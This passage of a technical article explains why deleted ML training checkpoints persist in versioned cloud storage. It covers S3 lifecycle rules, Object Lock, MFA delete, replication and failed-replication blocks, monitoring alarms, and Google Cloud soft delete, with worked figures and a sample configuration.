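The 523 saves total about 680 TB, while storage use grew by about 510 TB. If checkpoints made up all of that growth, roughly three quarters of what the run saved was still there at the end. The shared storage was a network file system, not an object store, so the figures don't measure the effect of versioning, but they show how much checkpoint data a mid-sized run can produce in under two months. If the same saves had gone to a versioned bucket without expiry, with rotation set to keep three, a listing would have shown about 4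 TB and the bucket would have held about 670 TB more.

Another experiment compared hiding data with deleting it, using training batches rather than weights. *BatchWeave* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps prepared batches in an object store, along with a manifest listing the batches that training processes may read. After each checkpoint, every process records how far it has read. Batches before the earliest of these positions are no longer needed, even if training restarts from the latest checkpoint. The system can trim them logically, so that nothing reads them, and can also delete the underlying objects.

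The researchers ran the same 1,010-step job twice, saving a checkpoint every 10 steps. With logical trimming alone, storage grew throughout the run and reached 34.85 GiB. With physical deletion as well, it never exceeded 9.76 GiB, a reduction of 72 percent. That percentage depends on the length of the run, because storage without physical deletion grows with every step, while storage with it depends mainly on how often the job saves a checkpoint. A run ten times as long might have reached about 350 GiB without physical deletion and still only about 10 GiB with it.

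A delete marker has much the same effect as the logical trim. If the bucket had used versioning and the system had sent simple deletes, storage in the second run would have kept growing as it did in the first.

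## Lifecycle rules and how they miss old versions

Training software rarely sends the version IDs that a permanent delete needs, so the practical way to clear old checkpoints out of a versioned bucket is a lifecycle rule, a bucket setting that makes S3 expire objects or move them to cheaper storage after a set time. S3 carries out these actions internally, without using the ordinary delete request, so the training job needs no permission to delete versions. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon S3 Lifecycle issues*, even a bucket policy that denies deletion doesn't stop a rule.

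Each rule has a filter that selects objects, a status (enabled or disabled) and one or more actions. A bucket can have an enabled rule that expires everything after seven days and still hold every checkpoint ever saved to it, because "expire" means something different in a versioned bucket.

### The four actions

AWS's *Lifecycle configuration elements* describes four actions that matter for deletion. With versioning enabled, they work as follows:

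| Action | Name in the configuration | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expire current versions | `Expiration` | Adds a delete marker and removes no data |
| Expire noncurrent versions | `NoncurrentVersionExpiration` | Permanently removes old versions |
| Remove leftover delete markers | `ExpiredObjectDeleteMarker` | Removes a marker once no versions remain behind it |
| Abort incomplete uploads | `AbortIncompleteMultipartUpload` | Removes the parts of uploads that nobody completed in time |

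An `Expiration` rule permanently removes objects from an unversioned bucket, but in a versioned bucket it acts like a simple delete, adding a delete marker and keeping the data as a noncurrent version. AWS gives the example of a versioned bucket with 100 objects and a rule that expires current versions after seven days. After the seventh day, the bucket contains 200 objects because S3 has added 100 delete markers and kept all the original data.

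Once a key has a delete marker on top and older versions behind it, the `Expiration` action does nothing more to it. The action therefore doesn't affect checkpoints that a training job has already hidden with simple deletes. In a bucket where the job rotates its own checkpoints, a rule for current versions affects only the last few, which the team wanted to keep.

With versioning suspended, `Expiration` again does what a simple delete does, so the only data it can remove is a null version.

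Lifecycle rules can also move old versions to a cheaper storage class such as Glacier, Amazon's archive storage, but someone can still restore the weights from there.

### From save to removal

S3 adds the number of days in the rule to the time the object was created, then rounds up to the next midnight UTC. In AWS's example, an object created at 00:05 UTC on 2 January under a one-day rule is one day old at 00:05 on 3 January, so it becomes eligible for expiration at 00:00 on 4 January, almost two days after it was created.

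Suppose a job saves a checkpoint at 10:00 UTC on 1 March to a bucket with versioning enabled. The bucket's rule expires current versions after 7 days and noncurrent versions after 30. Nobody overwrites or deletes the checkpoint in the meantime.

| Time (UTC) | What happens | State of the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 10:00 | The job saves the checkpoint | Visible |
| 8 March, 10:00 | The checkpoint is 7 days old, and S3 rounds up to midnight | Visible |
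| 9 March, soon after 00:00 | S3 adds a delete marker, which starts the 30-day clock | Hidden but recoverable |
| 8 April, soon after 00:00 | The 30 days end, and S3 rounds up again | Hidden but recoverable |
| 9 April, 00:00 | The old version becomes eligible for permanent removal | Recoverable until S3 removes it |

The two periods run consecutively and each is rounded up, so the weights stay in the bucket for about 39 days after the save. That is more than a month longer than someone would expect from the 7-day setting alone.

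If the job deletes its own old checkpoints, the first period no longer applies. A job that saves every two hours and keeps the last three checkpoints would hide the 10:00 checkpoint at about 16:00 the same day. The 30 days would end on the afternoon of 31 March, and the old version would become eligible for removal at midnight on 1 April.

Rounding also raises the earlier estimates of hidden data a little. With 12 saves a day and a 7-day expiry, the number of hidden checkpoints would range from 84 just after midnight to 96 just before it. The shortest period that AWS's *NoncurrentVersionExpiration* allows is one day, because it requires a whole number of days above zero. Even with that setting, the same job would have between 12 and 24 deleted checkpoints in the bucket at any time, or 168 to 336 TB.

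These are the earliest possible dates. S3 runs lifecycle rules once a day and queues eligible objects for later removal. AWS doesn't give a maximum delay. Rewind, a backup company that says it stores trillions of objects in S3, reports in *Mastering AWS lifecycle configuration* that the wait can last days or weeks, depending on the length of the queue.

A lower storage bill doesn't show that the old weights have been deleted. AWS's *Why isn't the lifecycle rule on my Amazon S3 bucket working* explains that charges change as soon as an object meets the rule's conditions, even if S3 hasn't finished the action.

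### Why the clock starts when a version is superseded

The 30-day period in the example started on 9 March, when S3 created the delete marker, not on 1 March. For a noncurrent version, S3 counts days from the creation of the next version of the same key, regardless of when the data was saved, and a delete marker counts as a version for this purpose.

Rewind had a rule that permanently deleted noncurrent versions after 365 days, yet a demo account still had a version that was more than two years old. An engineer found no delete marker or expiry date on it, and AWS support confirmed that the rule was working as designed. S3 counts the 365 days from when a version becomes noncurrent. This one dated from 31 January 2022 but stayed current until someone overwrote it on 12 September 2023, so S3 wouldn't remove it before 12 September 2024, when it would be 955 days old.

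Counting from the overwrite gives every noncurrent version the same recovery period, which matters because these versions exist so that people can undo mistakes. If S3 counted from the original save, someone who accidentally overwrote a two-year-old file would lose the old version at the next daily run, with almost no time to notice.

The number of days in a lifecycle rule for noncurrent versions doesn't indicate how old the model weights in the bucket are. The final checkpoint of a training run might sit untouched for three years before someone deletes it, and a 30-day rule starts counting only then. If nobody ever deletes or overwrites the checkpoint, the rule never applies to it.

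S3 also doesn't report when a noncurrent version will expire or which rule applies, although a request for a current object's details returns both. To work out the date, an administrator has to find the next newer version of the same key in a version listing and add the rule's number of days to that version's creation date.

### No rule for noncurrent versions

A thread on AWS's public question site, *Unable to Delete objects from versioned bucket using Lifecycle Rule*, shows the basic mistake. A user wanted to delete a versioned bucket containing about 120 TB, all of it more than two years old, and set up a lifecycle rule to empty it first. Four weeks later the bucket's size hadn't changed. An AWS employee replied that the rule was deleting only the latest versions. The user added an action for noncurrent versions and later reported that the objects were gone.

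A second user in the thread did have a rule for noncurrent versions, set to keep the newest 20. After two weeks, one file still had about 95 pages of versions in the console, and a week later it had about 120. AWS support said there was no guarantee of how long a lifecycle action would take. It's unclear from the thread whether a slow queue or something else was the cause, so this is weak evidence about typical delays, but it shows that a correct-looking rule can go for weeks without a visible result.

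### Filters that miss the checkpoints

A rule applies only to the objects its filter selects. The usual filter is a prefix, and S3 compares it with the start of each key character by character. Take the key `run7/step120000/shard0042`. Going by AWS's *How do I troubleshoot Amazon S3 Lifecycle configuration rule issues*, each of these prefixes would miss it:

- `Run7/`, because prefixes are case-sensitive
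- `/run7/`, because the key doesn't begin with a slash
- `run*/`, because prefixes can't contain wildcards

A rule with the wrong prefix can be enabled and contain the right actions, and the old versions will still build up.

A prefix that was correct when the rule was written can also become too narrow. A rule for `run7/` doesn't cover `run8/` or a `trash/` folder where a script puts old checkpoints. Each rule can include only one prefix and can't exclude any. A shorter prefix such as `run` would cover all the numbered runs, but also any other key that starts with those three letters.

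Tag filters depend on the upload software to tag files correctly. A tag is a key and a value that a program attaches to an object. If a rule filters for `type=checkpoint`, S3 skips every file without that exact tag. If the filter lists two tags, the object needs both. AWS's *Expiring objects* explains that S3 checks the tags again just before it expires an object, so removing a required tag while the object is queued cancels the expiration. A rule with a tag filter can't abort incomplete uploads or include the separate action for leftover delete markers, so a team that cleans up by tag needs another rule for those.

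Size filters exclude the exact value given, so a rule for objects larger than 512 MB would skip a checkpoint's chunks if each were exactly 512 MB.

### Rules left disabled

S3 ignores any lifecycle rule whose status is "Disabled". AWS's *Examples of S3 Lifecycle configurations* suggests disabling rules temporarily to test new ones or investigate a problem. This is sensible when, for example, an engineer has overwritten a checkpoint by mistake and wants to stop S3 from removing the old version. But the rule stays off until someone enables it again. It remains in the bucket's configuration with all its settings, so a reviewer who reads the number of days but not the status could easily mistake it for a working rule.

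### "Newer versions to retain" counts per key

The action for noncurrent versions has an optional second setting, `NewerNoncurrentVersions`, which the S3 console calls "Number of newer versions to retain". It accepts values from 1 to 100 and applies to each object separately. Someone who has just configured a training job to keep the last three checkpoints could mistake it for a bucket-wide version of the same setting that removes everything beyond the newest three.

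S3 counts the old versions to keep separately for each key. AWS's *Reduce storage costs with fewer noncurrent versions using Amazon S3 Lifecycle* gives the example of an image file with one current version and six old ones. With a setting of 2, S3 keeps the two newest of the six, however long ago they became noncurrent, and removes the other four. If a job always saved its checkpoints to the key `latest`, S3 would likewise keep two old ones indefinitely.

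Most training software gives each checkpoint a new name that includes the step number. Each key then has only one version containing data, which becomes noncurrent when the job deletes the checkpoint. A rule that retains a set number of noncurrent versions per key never removes that version, because the key has no newer noncurrent ones. In the earlier example of a 60-day run with 717 hidden checkpoints, a rule that deletes noncurrent versions after 30 days but retains the newest 3 per key would remove nothing, and all 10,000 TB would stay. Without the version limit, the same rule would have removed about half by day 60 and the rest within about a month. The delete markers would stay too, because S3 removes a marker only when no versions remain behind it.

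One of AWS's examples could lead a reader to retain old versions by mistake. It expires current versions after 60 days and noncurrent versions after 30, with 10 versions to retain. The text says that S3 permanently removes all versions 90 days after an object's creation, but adds that more than 10 newer noncurrent versions must exist before S3 can remove a given one. Checkpoints with unique names never meet that condition, so the 90-day removal never happens for them. A team that copies the example can avoid this by leaving out the line that retains 10 versions.

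### Object Lock

Companies can deliberately block deletion with Object Lock, an S3 feature that prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a particular version of an object. They use it to meet record-keeping rules and to protect backups from ransomware. It works only in buckets with versioning enabled. According to AWS's *Object Lock considerations*, once an administrator enables it on a bucket, they can't disable it or suspend versioning there.

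Lifecycle rules still run on locked objects. S3 adds a delete marker to a locked checkpoint on schedule, which hides the checkpoint from the ordinary listing, but when the noncurrent version becomes due for removal, S3 leaves it in place.

How long it stays depends on the type of lock, which AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* sets out:

| Lock | When it ends | Who can remove it early |
|---|---|---|
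| Retention period, governance mode | On a set date | Users with a special permission |
| Retention period, compliance mode | On a set date | Nobody, including the account's root user |
| Legal hold | When someone removes it | Any user with permission to manage legal holds |

In compliance mode, the only way to delete a version before its retention date is to delete the whole AWS account. A bucket can have a default retention period, which S3 applies to every new version. Suppose the bucket in the timeline had a default of one year. S3 would still hide the 1 March checkpoint on 9 March, but it couldn't remove the data on 9 April, and the weights would remain until at least the following 1 March. Every checkpoint the job saved would be locked too, including those that rotation hid within hours. In the earlier example, each day of training would lock another 168 TB.

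AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026) announced a retention period with no fixed end date. S3 keeps moving the end date forward until someone releases the event hold, then fixes it at a chosen duration after the release. AWS intends this for cases such as keeping a contract for some years after it closes. A bucket's default setting can place an event hold on every new version, so if a team stored checkpoints in such a bucket and nobody released the holds, lifecycle rules would never remove the checkpoints.

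A developer may well want to lock the final weights of an important model, since the lock also stops an attacker from destroying them. Applying the same default lock to routine checkpoints stops lifecycle rules from deleting them while the lock lasts, a problem that developers can avoid by keeping the two in separate buckets. S3 also does not expire objects whose replication is pending or has failed, and AWS extended this block in April 2026.

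### MFA delete

MFA (multi-factor authentication) delete is an older protection. When it is on, any request to permanently delete a version or change the bucket's versioning state must include a six-digit code from an approved device as well as the usual credentials. AWS's *Configuring MFA delete* explains that only the account's root user can turn it on, and only through the command line or the API, not the web console.

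A lifecycle rule can't enter the code that MFA delete requires, and AWS's *How S3 Lifecycle interacts with other bucket configurations* confirms that S3 doesn't support lifecycle configurations on buckets with MFA delete. This rules out all four lifecycle actions, including aborting incomplete uploads.

Simple deletes don't need the MFA code, so a training job can still hide old checkpoints in a bucket with MFA delete on. Only a person with the MFA device can permanently remove them. The owner may want this for a small number of release models. It is unworkable for a run that produces 27,000 files every two hours, and the bucket will keep everything unless the owner turns MFA delete off and adds a lifecycle rule.

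### A configuration that works

This configuration suits a versioned bucket used only for checkpoints, where the training software deletes old checkpoints itself:

```xml
<LifecycleConfiguration>
  <Rule>
    <ID>remove-old-checkpoints</ID>
    <Filter></Filter>
    <Status>Enabled</Status>
    <Expiration>
      <ExpiredObjectDeleteMarker>true</ExpiredObjectDeleteMarker>
    </Expiration>
    <NoncurrentVersionExpiration>
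      <NoncurrentDays>7</NoncurrentDays>
    </NoncurrentVersionExpiration>
    <AbortIncompleteMultipartUpload>
      <DaysAfterInitiation>7</DaysAfterInitiation>
    </AbortIncompleteMultipartUpload>
  </Rule>
</LifecycleConfiguration>
```

- `ID` is a name for the rule, which can be anything up to 255 characters.
- `Filter` is empty, so the rule covers the whole bucket, including new runs and any `trash/` folder. In a shared bucket, it would need a prefix.
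- `Status` turns the rule on.
- `ExpiredObjectDeleteMarker` removes each delete marker after the last version behind it has gone. It frees almost no space but keeps version listings short.
- `NoncurrentDays` does the main work. S3 permanently removes each old version seven days after a delete or an overwrite, plus rounding and any delay. There is no `NewerNoncurrentVersions` line, so age is the only test.
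- `DaysAfterInitiation` removes the parts of any upload still incomplete seven days after it began. S3 counts from the start of the upload, so the limit should be longer than the slowest genuine upload.

The configuration deliberately has no time limit for current versions. With a 7-day limit, S3 would hide the final checkpoint about a week after training ended and permanently remove it about a week later, even though nobody had asked to delete it. A team that wants S3 to expire current checkpoints can replace the `ExpiredObjectDeleteMarker` line with `<Days>7</Days>`. S3 doesn't allow both in one rule, but a rule with `Days` also removes leftover delete markers once they are old enough.

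A new rule applies to existing objects as well as later ones. In a bucket with years of hidden checkpoints, most old versions would become eligible for deletion at the first daily run, and AWS can't recover them once S3 removes them. Uploading a lifecycle configuration replaces the existing one, so the new file has to include any existing rules that are still needed.

Before enabling the rule, a team should check the version listing for anything it wants to keep. AWS recommends restoring an old version by copying it to the same key instead of removing the delete marker, because the removal can take time to spread through S3's systems. Until then, the lifecycle rule may still treat the version as noncurrent and permanently delete the checkpoint.

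## Replication, replication lag and copies that outlive the original

A lifecycle rule applies only to its own bucket. An administrator can set S3 to copy each new object to another bucket, which may be in a different region (a separate group of AWS data centers) or a different AWS account. AWS calls this replication, and the copy is a replica. The replica protects the weights against a regional disaster or a mistaken deletion. It is a complete checkpoint, billed separately, and deleting the original never removes the replica's data.

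### How S3 makes a replica

The administrator attaches a replication configuration to the source bucket. According to AWS's *Replication configuration file elements*, it can contain up to 1,000 rules, each with a destination bucket and an optional filter by prefix or tag. It also names a role with the permissions S3 needs to read from the source bucket and write to the destination buckets. When a program uploads a matching object, S3 accepts the upload and then copies the object in the background. The replica has the same key and version ID as the original. By default, the account that owns the original also owns the replica, but an administrator can transfer ownership to the destination account, whose access controls may be weaker.

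AWS's *Requirements and considerations for replication* requires versioning on both the source and destination buckets, probably because S3 copies objects some time after they are uploaded. If a job overwrites `latest` before S3 copies it, the version ID still identifies which data to copy. At the destination, versioning prevents an incoming copy from destroying an earlier one.

A team that wants to replicate an unversioned S3 bucket has to enable versioning first, and from then on the training job's simple deletes only hide old checkpoints. AWS advises adding a noncurrent-version expiration rule at that point to preserve the earlier permanent deletion. S3 returns an error if anyone tries to turn off versioning on the source bucket while the replication configuration is in place.

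Replication applies to objects uploaded after the administrator adds the configuration. For older objects, AWS offers a separate tool, Batch Replication, which can also copy noncurrent versions. Thorne (2025), in *What Happened to 17 Million S3 Objects?*, describes using both to move a bucket of 174 million objects, about 18 TB, between regions. Only 157 million arrived. The missing 17 million were delete markers whose object versions no longer existed, and a 9.6 GB difference in size came from unfinished uploads, some of them five years old. The old object versions that he checked had all been copied. A migration of this kind therefore copies hidden checkpoints too. In the earlier example of a 60-day run with no expiry, a bucket that appears to hold 42 TB would send about 10,000 TB to the new region.

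S3 doesn't replicate replicas. If bucket A replicates to B, and B replicates to C, then C receives new objects uploaded to B but not the replicas that came from A. Changing a rule's destination sends new checkpoints to the new bucket but leaves earlier replicas in the old one, which no longer appears in the configuration.

### What a deletion does to the replica

The effect of a deletion depends partly on the format of the replication configuration. AWS supports both the current format, V2, and an older one, V1. A configuration is V2 if its rules contain a `Filter` element or if it uses Replication Time Control, a paid option for faster copying. Each V2 rule has a `DeleteMarkerReplication` setting, which is normally off.

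The table shows what S3 copies to the destination after each kind of deletion at the source. It combines the main rules from two AWS pages, *What does Amazon S3 replicate?* and *Replicating delete markers between buckets*.

| Deletion at the source | V1 | V2, default | V2, delete-marker replication on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple delete by a user or program | Delete marker | Nothing | Delete marker |
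| Permanent delete of a version | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Lifecycle rule adds a delete marker | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Lifecycle rule permanently removes a version | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Deleting a checkpoint at the source sends the destination at most a delete marker, which hides the replica but leaves its data in place. Even if someone permanently deletes every version at the source and confirms this with a version listing, the replica still contains the full weights.

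The "delete marker" entries have a few exceptions. A V2 rule that selects objects by tag can't copy delete markers. AWS also states that S3 doesn't copy markers between accounts by default, so a team with replicas in another account should test this before relying on either format. S3 needs a separate permission, `s3:ReplicateDelete`, to write markers at the destination. If the role lacks it, checkpoints can replicate while their markers don't.

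An administrator can easily end up with V1 by accident. The S3 console creates V2 configurations, but the shortest sample in AWS's documentation has no `Filter` element, so anyone who copies it into a script gets V1, which replicates delete markers. The command `aws s3api get-bucket-replication` prints a bucket's configuration, which shows whether it is V1 or V2.

Some older advice on the two formats is out of date. In *Managing delete marker replication in Amazon S3*, AWS originally told customers to use V1 if they wanted deletions to reach the replica, because V2 couldn't copy delete markers. AWS announced delete marker replication for V2 in *Amazon S3 Replication adds support for replicating delete markers* (2020). The original advice, which was partly about complying with privacy law, also called for suitable lifecycle rules on both buckets to remove the data, which a copied marker doesn't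 do.

Restoring a checkpoint creates a different mismatch. Suppose S3 has copied a delete marker to the destination, and an administrator then restores the original by permanently deleting the marker at the source. S3 doesn't copy permanent deletes, so the marker at the destination should stay and keep the replica hidden, even though the original is visible again.

### Protection from malicious deletion

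AWS says replication does not copy permanent deletes because this "protects data from malicious deletions". The same explanation appears in AWS documentation from January 2017. If replication did copy them, an attacker with full control of the source bucket could destroy the backup with the same requests used to destroy the originals. Keeping the replica in a separate account with different credentials makes it even harder to reach.

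That is a good reason, and a developer with one final model to protect should want this behavior. But S3 cannot distinguish an attacker's permanent delete from an owner's, so the owner has to delete the replica separately.

S3 copies an object's Object Lock retention settings to its replica. If the original has none, the replica gets the destination bucket's default retention period. With a one-year default, a team could delete an unlocked checkpoint at the source and find that nobody can delete its replica until the year ends.

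### Lifecycle settings stay behind

S3 replication doesn't copy bucket settings, including lifecycle rules, so a destination bucket starts with no cleanup rules even if the source has them. AWS presents this as a benefit because the two buckets can have different configurations.

Take the same 60-day run, which keeps the last three checkpoints. The source bucket permanently removes noncurrent versions after seven days, and the destination has no lifecycle rules. If replication keeps up, the buckets would contain the following on day 60:

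| Bucket | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 42 TB | about 1,180 TB |
| Destination, marker replication off | 10,080 TB | none |
| Destination, marker replication on | 42 TB | about 10,000 TB |

The destination bucket holds the same amount of data whether delete marker replication is on or off. When it is off, an ordinary listing of the destination shows all 720 checkpoints, though someone who checks only the source would miss them. Turning it on makes the two buckets' listings match but hides 717 of the checkpoints at the destination.

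AWS suggests enabling the same lifecycle configuration on both buckets, but this can fail for checkpoints with unique names. The configuration at the end of the last section sets no time limit for current versions. Without delete marker replication, nothing makes the replicas at the destination noncurrent, so the rule would never remove them. With it on, the same rule works, because the training job's simple deletes also make the replicas noncurrent.

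S3 never replicates delete markers created by a lifecycle rule, so if a rule at the source hides the old checkpoints, the destination needs its own rule to expire current versions. That rule counts from the creation of the original object, so a replica that arrives two days late doesn't get two extra days.

### How long a copy takes

Deleting an object at the source can have a different outcome before replication finishes than afterward. According to AWS's *Why is it taking a long time to replicate Amazon S3 objects*, replication between regions typically takes under 15 minutes but sometimes takes up to 48 hours. Large objects can take several hours.

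The minimum time is the size of the data divided by the transfer rate. A byte is 8 bits, so a 14 TB checkpoint is 112,000 gigabits. The table uses three hypothetical transfer rates and assumes that S3 sustains each one throughout:

| Transfer rate | Weights only (2 TB) | Full checkpoint (14 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Gbit/s | about 5 minutes | about 37 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | about 27 minutes | about 3.1 hours |
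| 1 Gbit/s | about 4.4 hours | about 31 hours |

If a job saves 14 TB every two hours, replication needs an average of 15.6 Gbit/s to keep up. At 10 Gbit/s, S3 would copy 9 TB between saves and the backlog would grow by 5 TB each time. By the end of the 60-day run, the backlog would reach 3,600 TB and take another 33 days to clear.

Customers who need faster copies can pay for Replication Time Control. AWS's *Meeting compliance requirements with S3 Replication Time Control* describes it as replicating 99.9 percent of objects within 15 minutes. Another AWS page gives 99.99 percent, but the *Amazon S3 Replication Time Control Feature Service Level Agreement* sets the threshold for compensation at 99.9 percent. Customers receive a credit against future charges for the feature, starting at 10 percent of the affected charges and rising to 100 percent if fewer than 95 percent of objects arrive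 on time.

This commitment doesn't cover delete markers, so a replica can remain visible for some time after a simple delete at the source, even if marker replication is on and the customer pays for the faster service. It also doesn't apply while the transfer rate exceeds a quota, which is 1 Gbit/s by default. At that rate, S3 can move about 112 GB in 15 minutes. Copying a 14 TB checkpoint in the same time would require about 124 Gbit/s, so a team that wants the commitment to cover its full checkpoints has to ask AWS for a much higher quota.

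Problems at AWS can also delay replication. The Stack's *AWS's S3 data replication falters in US-EAST-1 as hyperscaler tackles "backlog"* reported that a problem in AWS's Northern Virginia region delayed replication from 17 to 20 October 2023. AWS told customers that lifecycle rules wouldn't act on the affected data until S3 had cleared the whole backlog. Old checkpoints in that backlog would have stayed at the source for up to three extra days.

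### Deleting a checkpoint before its copy is finished

S3 gives each source object eligible for replication a replication status of `PENDING`, `COMPLETED` or `FAILED`. A replica normally has the status `REPLICA`. Anyone with permission to read an object's details can see its status.

If someone permanently deletes a version while its replication to a destination is pending, S3 can no longer copy it, so the version has no replica there. AWS's *Receiving replication failure events with Amazon S3 Event Notifications* lists an error code for this, `SrcVersionNotFound`, which indicates that the source version may have been deleted before replication finished.

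A simple delete probably doesn't stop a pending replication, because S3 can still read the version in the bucket. A lifecycle rule can't interrupt it either, because S3 delays lifecycle actions on objects waiting to be replicated. However, a cleanup script can stop the replication by permanently deleting the version.

Deleting a checkpoint made of thousands of files before replication finishes may leave a partial copy. Suppose S3 replicates the 14 TB checkpoint at 10 Gbit/s, and an administrator permanently deletes all 27,000 files one hour after the upload. By then, S3 has copied about 4.5 TB, or roughly 8,700 files. Those replicas survive, but S3 can no longer copy the remaining files. The surviving files don't make a working model, but they contain about a third of the checkpoint, and the source bucket has no trace of them.

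AWS's *Getting replication status information* recommends checking an object's status before deleting it, to make sure that a replica exists. An administrator trying to destroy every copy needs the same check to learn whether there is a replica to delete as well. `COMPLETED` means there is one, and `PENDING` means one may still be created. A permanent delete removes the source version, so the administrator has to record its status and the destination buckets beforehand.

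### How a failed copy keeps the original alive

If a region or bucket is briefly unavailable, an object's replication status stays `PENDING`, and S3 resumes copying when the service recovers. A missing permission or an unusable encryption key changes the status to `FAILED`.

Until April 2026, S3 suspended lifecycle actions on an object only while its replication status was pending. According to an earlier edition of AWS's *Getting replication status information*, the actions resumed once the status became `COMPLETED` or `FAILED`, so an object that failed to replicate still expired on schedule. AWS then announced in *Amazon S3 Lifecycle pauses actions on objects that are unable to replicate* (2026) that S3 would no longer expire such objects or move them to another storage class. AWS applied the change automatically to existing lifecycle configurations in 37 regions, so a cleanup rule tested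 in March could behave differently in May without anyone editing it.

The block covers both current and noncurrent versions, as AWS notes, so it stops the lifecycle action that does most of the work in a checkpoint bucket. A single change elsewhere can set it off. Suppose that an engineer tidies up the encryption keys in the destination region and disables the one that S3 uses for replicas:

1. The training job keeps uploading checkpoints to the source without errors, because the source uses a different key.
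2. S3 can't encrypt the new replicas and marks each new source object `FAILED`.
3. The job rotates its checkpoints as usual, which makes the old versions noncurrent.
4. Seven days later, those versions would normally become due for permanent removal. S3 leaves them in place.

The amount of hidden data barely changes for the first week, because S3 is still removing checkpoints that replicated before the engineer disabled the key. After that, it grows by 168 TB a day. Thirty days after the change, the source bucket would hold about 5,000 TB of hidden checkpoints instead of the usual 1,180 TB. AWS's *Detect stalled Amazon S3 live replication to prevent unexpected storage costs* estimates that an extra month of standard storage costs about $23 per terabyte. At that rate, the hidden data would cost about $115,000 a month, up from $27,000.

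The same thing happens if an administrator removes a permission from the replication role, adds a policy to the destination bucket that denies the role access, or deletes the destination bucket. If the administrator deletes the bucket to get rid of unwanted replicas but forgets to remove the replication rule, S3 will not expire new checkpoints at the source.

A source object marked `FAILED` may still have a replica. If a bucket replicates to several destinations, one failure is enough to mark the object `FAILED`, even if every other copy succeeded. S3 also uses this status when the data arrives without some of its metadata, such as tags or lock settings. In either case, the original checkpoint stays in the source bucket, and a complete copy of the weights may also exist elsewhere.

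The change can save the only good copy of a model. Suppose a team keeps final weights in the source bucket for 30 days before a lifecycle rule deletes them, and relies on a replica for long-term storage. Under the old behavior, a wrong permission could have stopped S3 from making the replica, and the rule would still have deleted the original. The newsletter Last Week in AWS welcomed the change and commented, "The fact this wasn't always the behavior is the scary part." For a final model, keeping unwanted data for a few months is much better than losing the weights. The team intended to delete routine checkpoints anyway, so it can avoid the problem by not replicating them.

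### Repairing the permission isn't enough

Once the engineer enables the key again, new checkpoints replicate normally and S3 can expire them on schedule. Checkpoints that already failed to replicate stay `FAILED`, because S3 doesn't retry them. The hidden data stops growing, but the 5,000 TB remains until someone deals with it.

AWS's usual remedy is to run Batch Replication on all objects with a `FAILED` status. When the copies succeed, their status changes to `COMPLETED` and the lifecycle rule can act on the originals again. This works well for data the team wants to keep, but for old checkpoints it means copying thousands of terabytes of unwanted weights to another bucket so that S3 can remove them from this one. At a sustained 10 Gbit/s, copying 5,000 TB would take about 46 days. The replicas would then stay in the destination bucket unless it had its own lifecycle rule to remove them.

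AWS also lets teams delete unneeded objects that failed to replicate, using its Batch Operations tool with custom code. The block applies only to lifecycle actions, so a permanent delete still works. Deletion is usually the better choice for discarded checkpoints, but the team should first check whether any other destination received a copy.

### Metrics and alarms

Four metrics in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, can reveal a replication problem within minutes. Unless the customer uses Replication Time Control, they are off by default, and an administrator has to enable them for each replication rule. AWS puts the price at about $1.20 a month per rule, plus $0.10 for each alarm.

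The table combines details from AWS's *Using S3 Replication metrics* with the alarm settings that AWS suggests in its post on stalled replication.

| Metric | Region where it appears | Suggested alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that failed | Source | At least one failure in each of three consecutive 5-minute periods |
| Operations pending | Destination | Average above 1,000 for six consecutive hours |
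| Replication latency | Destination | More than 15 minutes behind for 30 minutes |
| Bytes pending | Destination | None given |

The failure metric is the most useful of the four for this problem. AWS's *Amazon S3 adds new visibility into object replication status* (2023) introduced it as a way to find configuration mistakes such as a wrongly set role. It is the only one that S3 still publishes after someone deletes the destination bucket. An administrator has to create each alarm in the region where its metric appears, because an alarm in the wrong region receives no data.

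The suggested thresholds don't suit every training job. Checkpoints arrive in bursts, so a save every two hours might produce failures in only one or two 5-minute periods and never trigger the failure alarm. A team could set that alarm to go off after a single period with failures. The backlog alarm counts operations, not bytes. If a job saves its weights as one 2 TB object every two hours, 1,000 pending copies would be 83 days of saves. An alarm on bytes pending would go off much sooner.

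An administrator can have S3 send a notification for each object that fails to replicate, but only if replication metrics are on. The message includes the object's key, its version ID and a reason such as `DstKmsKeyInvalidState`, which indicates that the encryption key at the destination is disabled or otherwise unusable. AWS recommends collecting these messages in a queue instead of emailing them, since one bad permission can affect thousands of objects.

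The failure metric records failures as they happen, not the number of failed objects still in the bucket, so an alarm created in June won't reveal checkpoints that failed in May. To find those, the administrator needs an S3 Inventory report that includes replication status and covers all versions, because rotation has probably hidden most of the failed checkpoints from the ordinary listing.

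## Google Cloud, Azure and S3-compatible stores

Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage both have versioning and soft delete, a separate setting that keeps deleted objects restorable for a fixed period. A delete request that would destroy a file in an unversioned S3 bucket may leave it recoverable for a week on Google Cloud, even if nobody has changed the default settings. Several other companies offer stores that accept S3 requests and mostly copy S3's deletion rules, but some of these stores have failed to follow those rules.

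### Google's soft delete

Google introduced soft delete in March 2024 and turned it on for all new and existing buckets, with a seven-day retention window. *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* explains that accidental and malicious deletions were among the top data protection concerns in Google's customer surveys, and that the company expected only a modest effect on most bills. A bucket's owner can set the window from 7 to 90 days, or turn the feature off by setting it to zero.

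Google Cloud's soft delete keeps an object's data when a program deletes or overwrites the object or a lifecycle rule removes it. The object then appears in listings only if the request asks for soft-deleted objects. Nobody can read it until a user restores it, whereas anyone with the right permission can download a noncurrent version from S3. Restoring the object creates a new live copy, and the soft-deleted original stays until its retention window ends. If an engineer restores a 2 TB file to find out which model it contains and then deletes it again, the bucket holds two soft-deleted copies, and Google keeps the newer one for a full week.

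Soft-deleted objects cannot be removed before their original window ends, even by turning the feature off, which affects only later deletions. Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete* recommends waiting at least 30 seconds after turning it off before starting a bulk deletion, because the new setting takes time to spread. A script that turns soft delete off and immediately deletes a checkpoint's 27,000 files could leave some of them in storage for another week.

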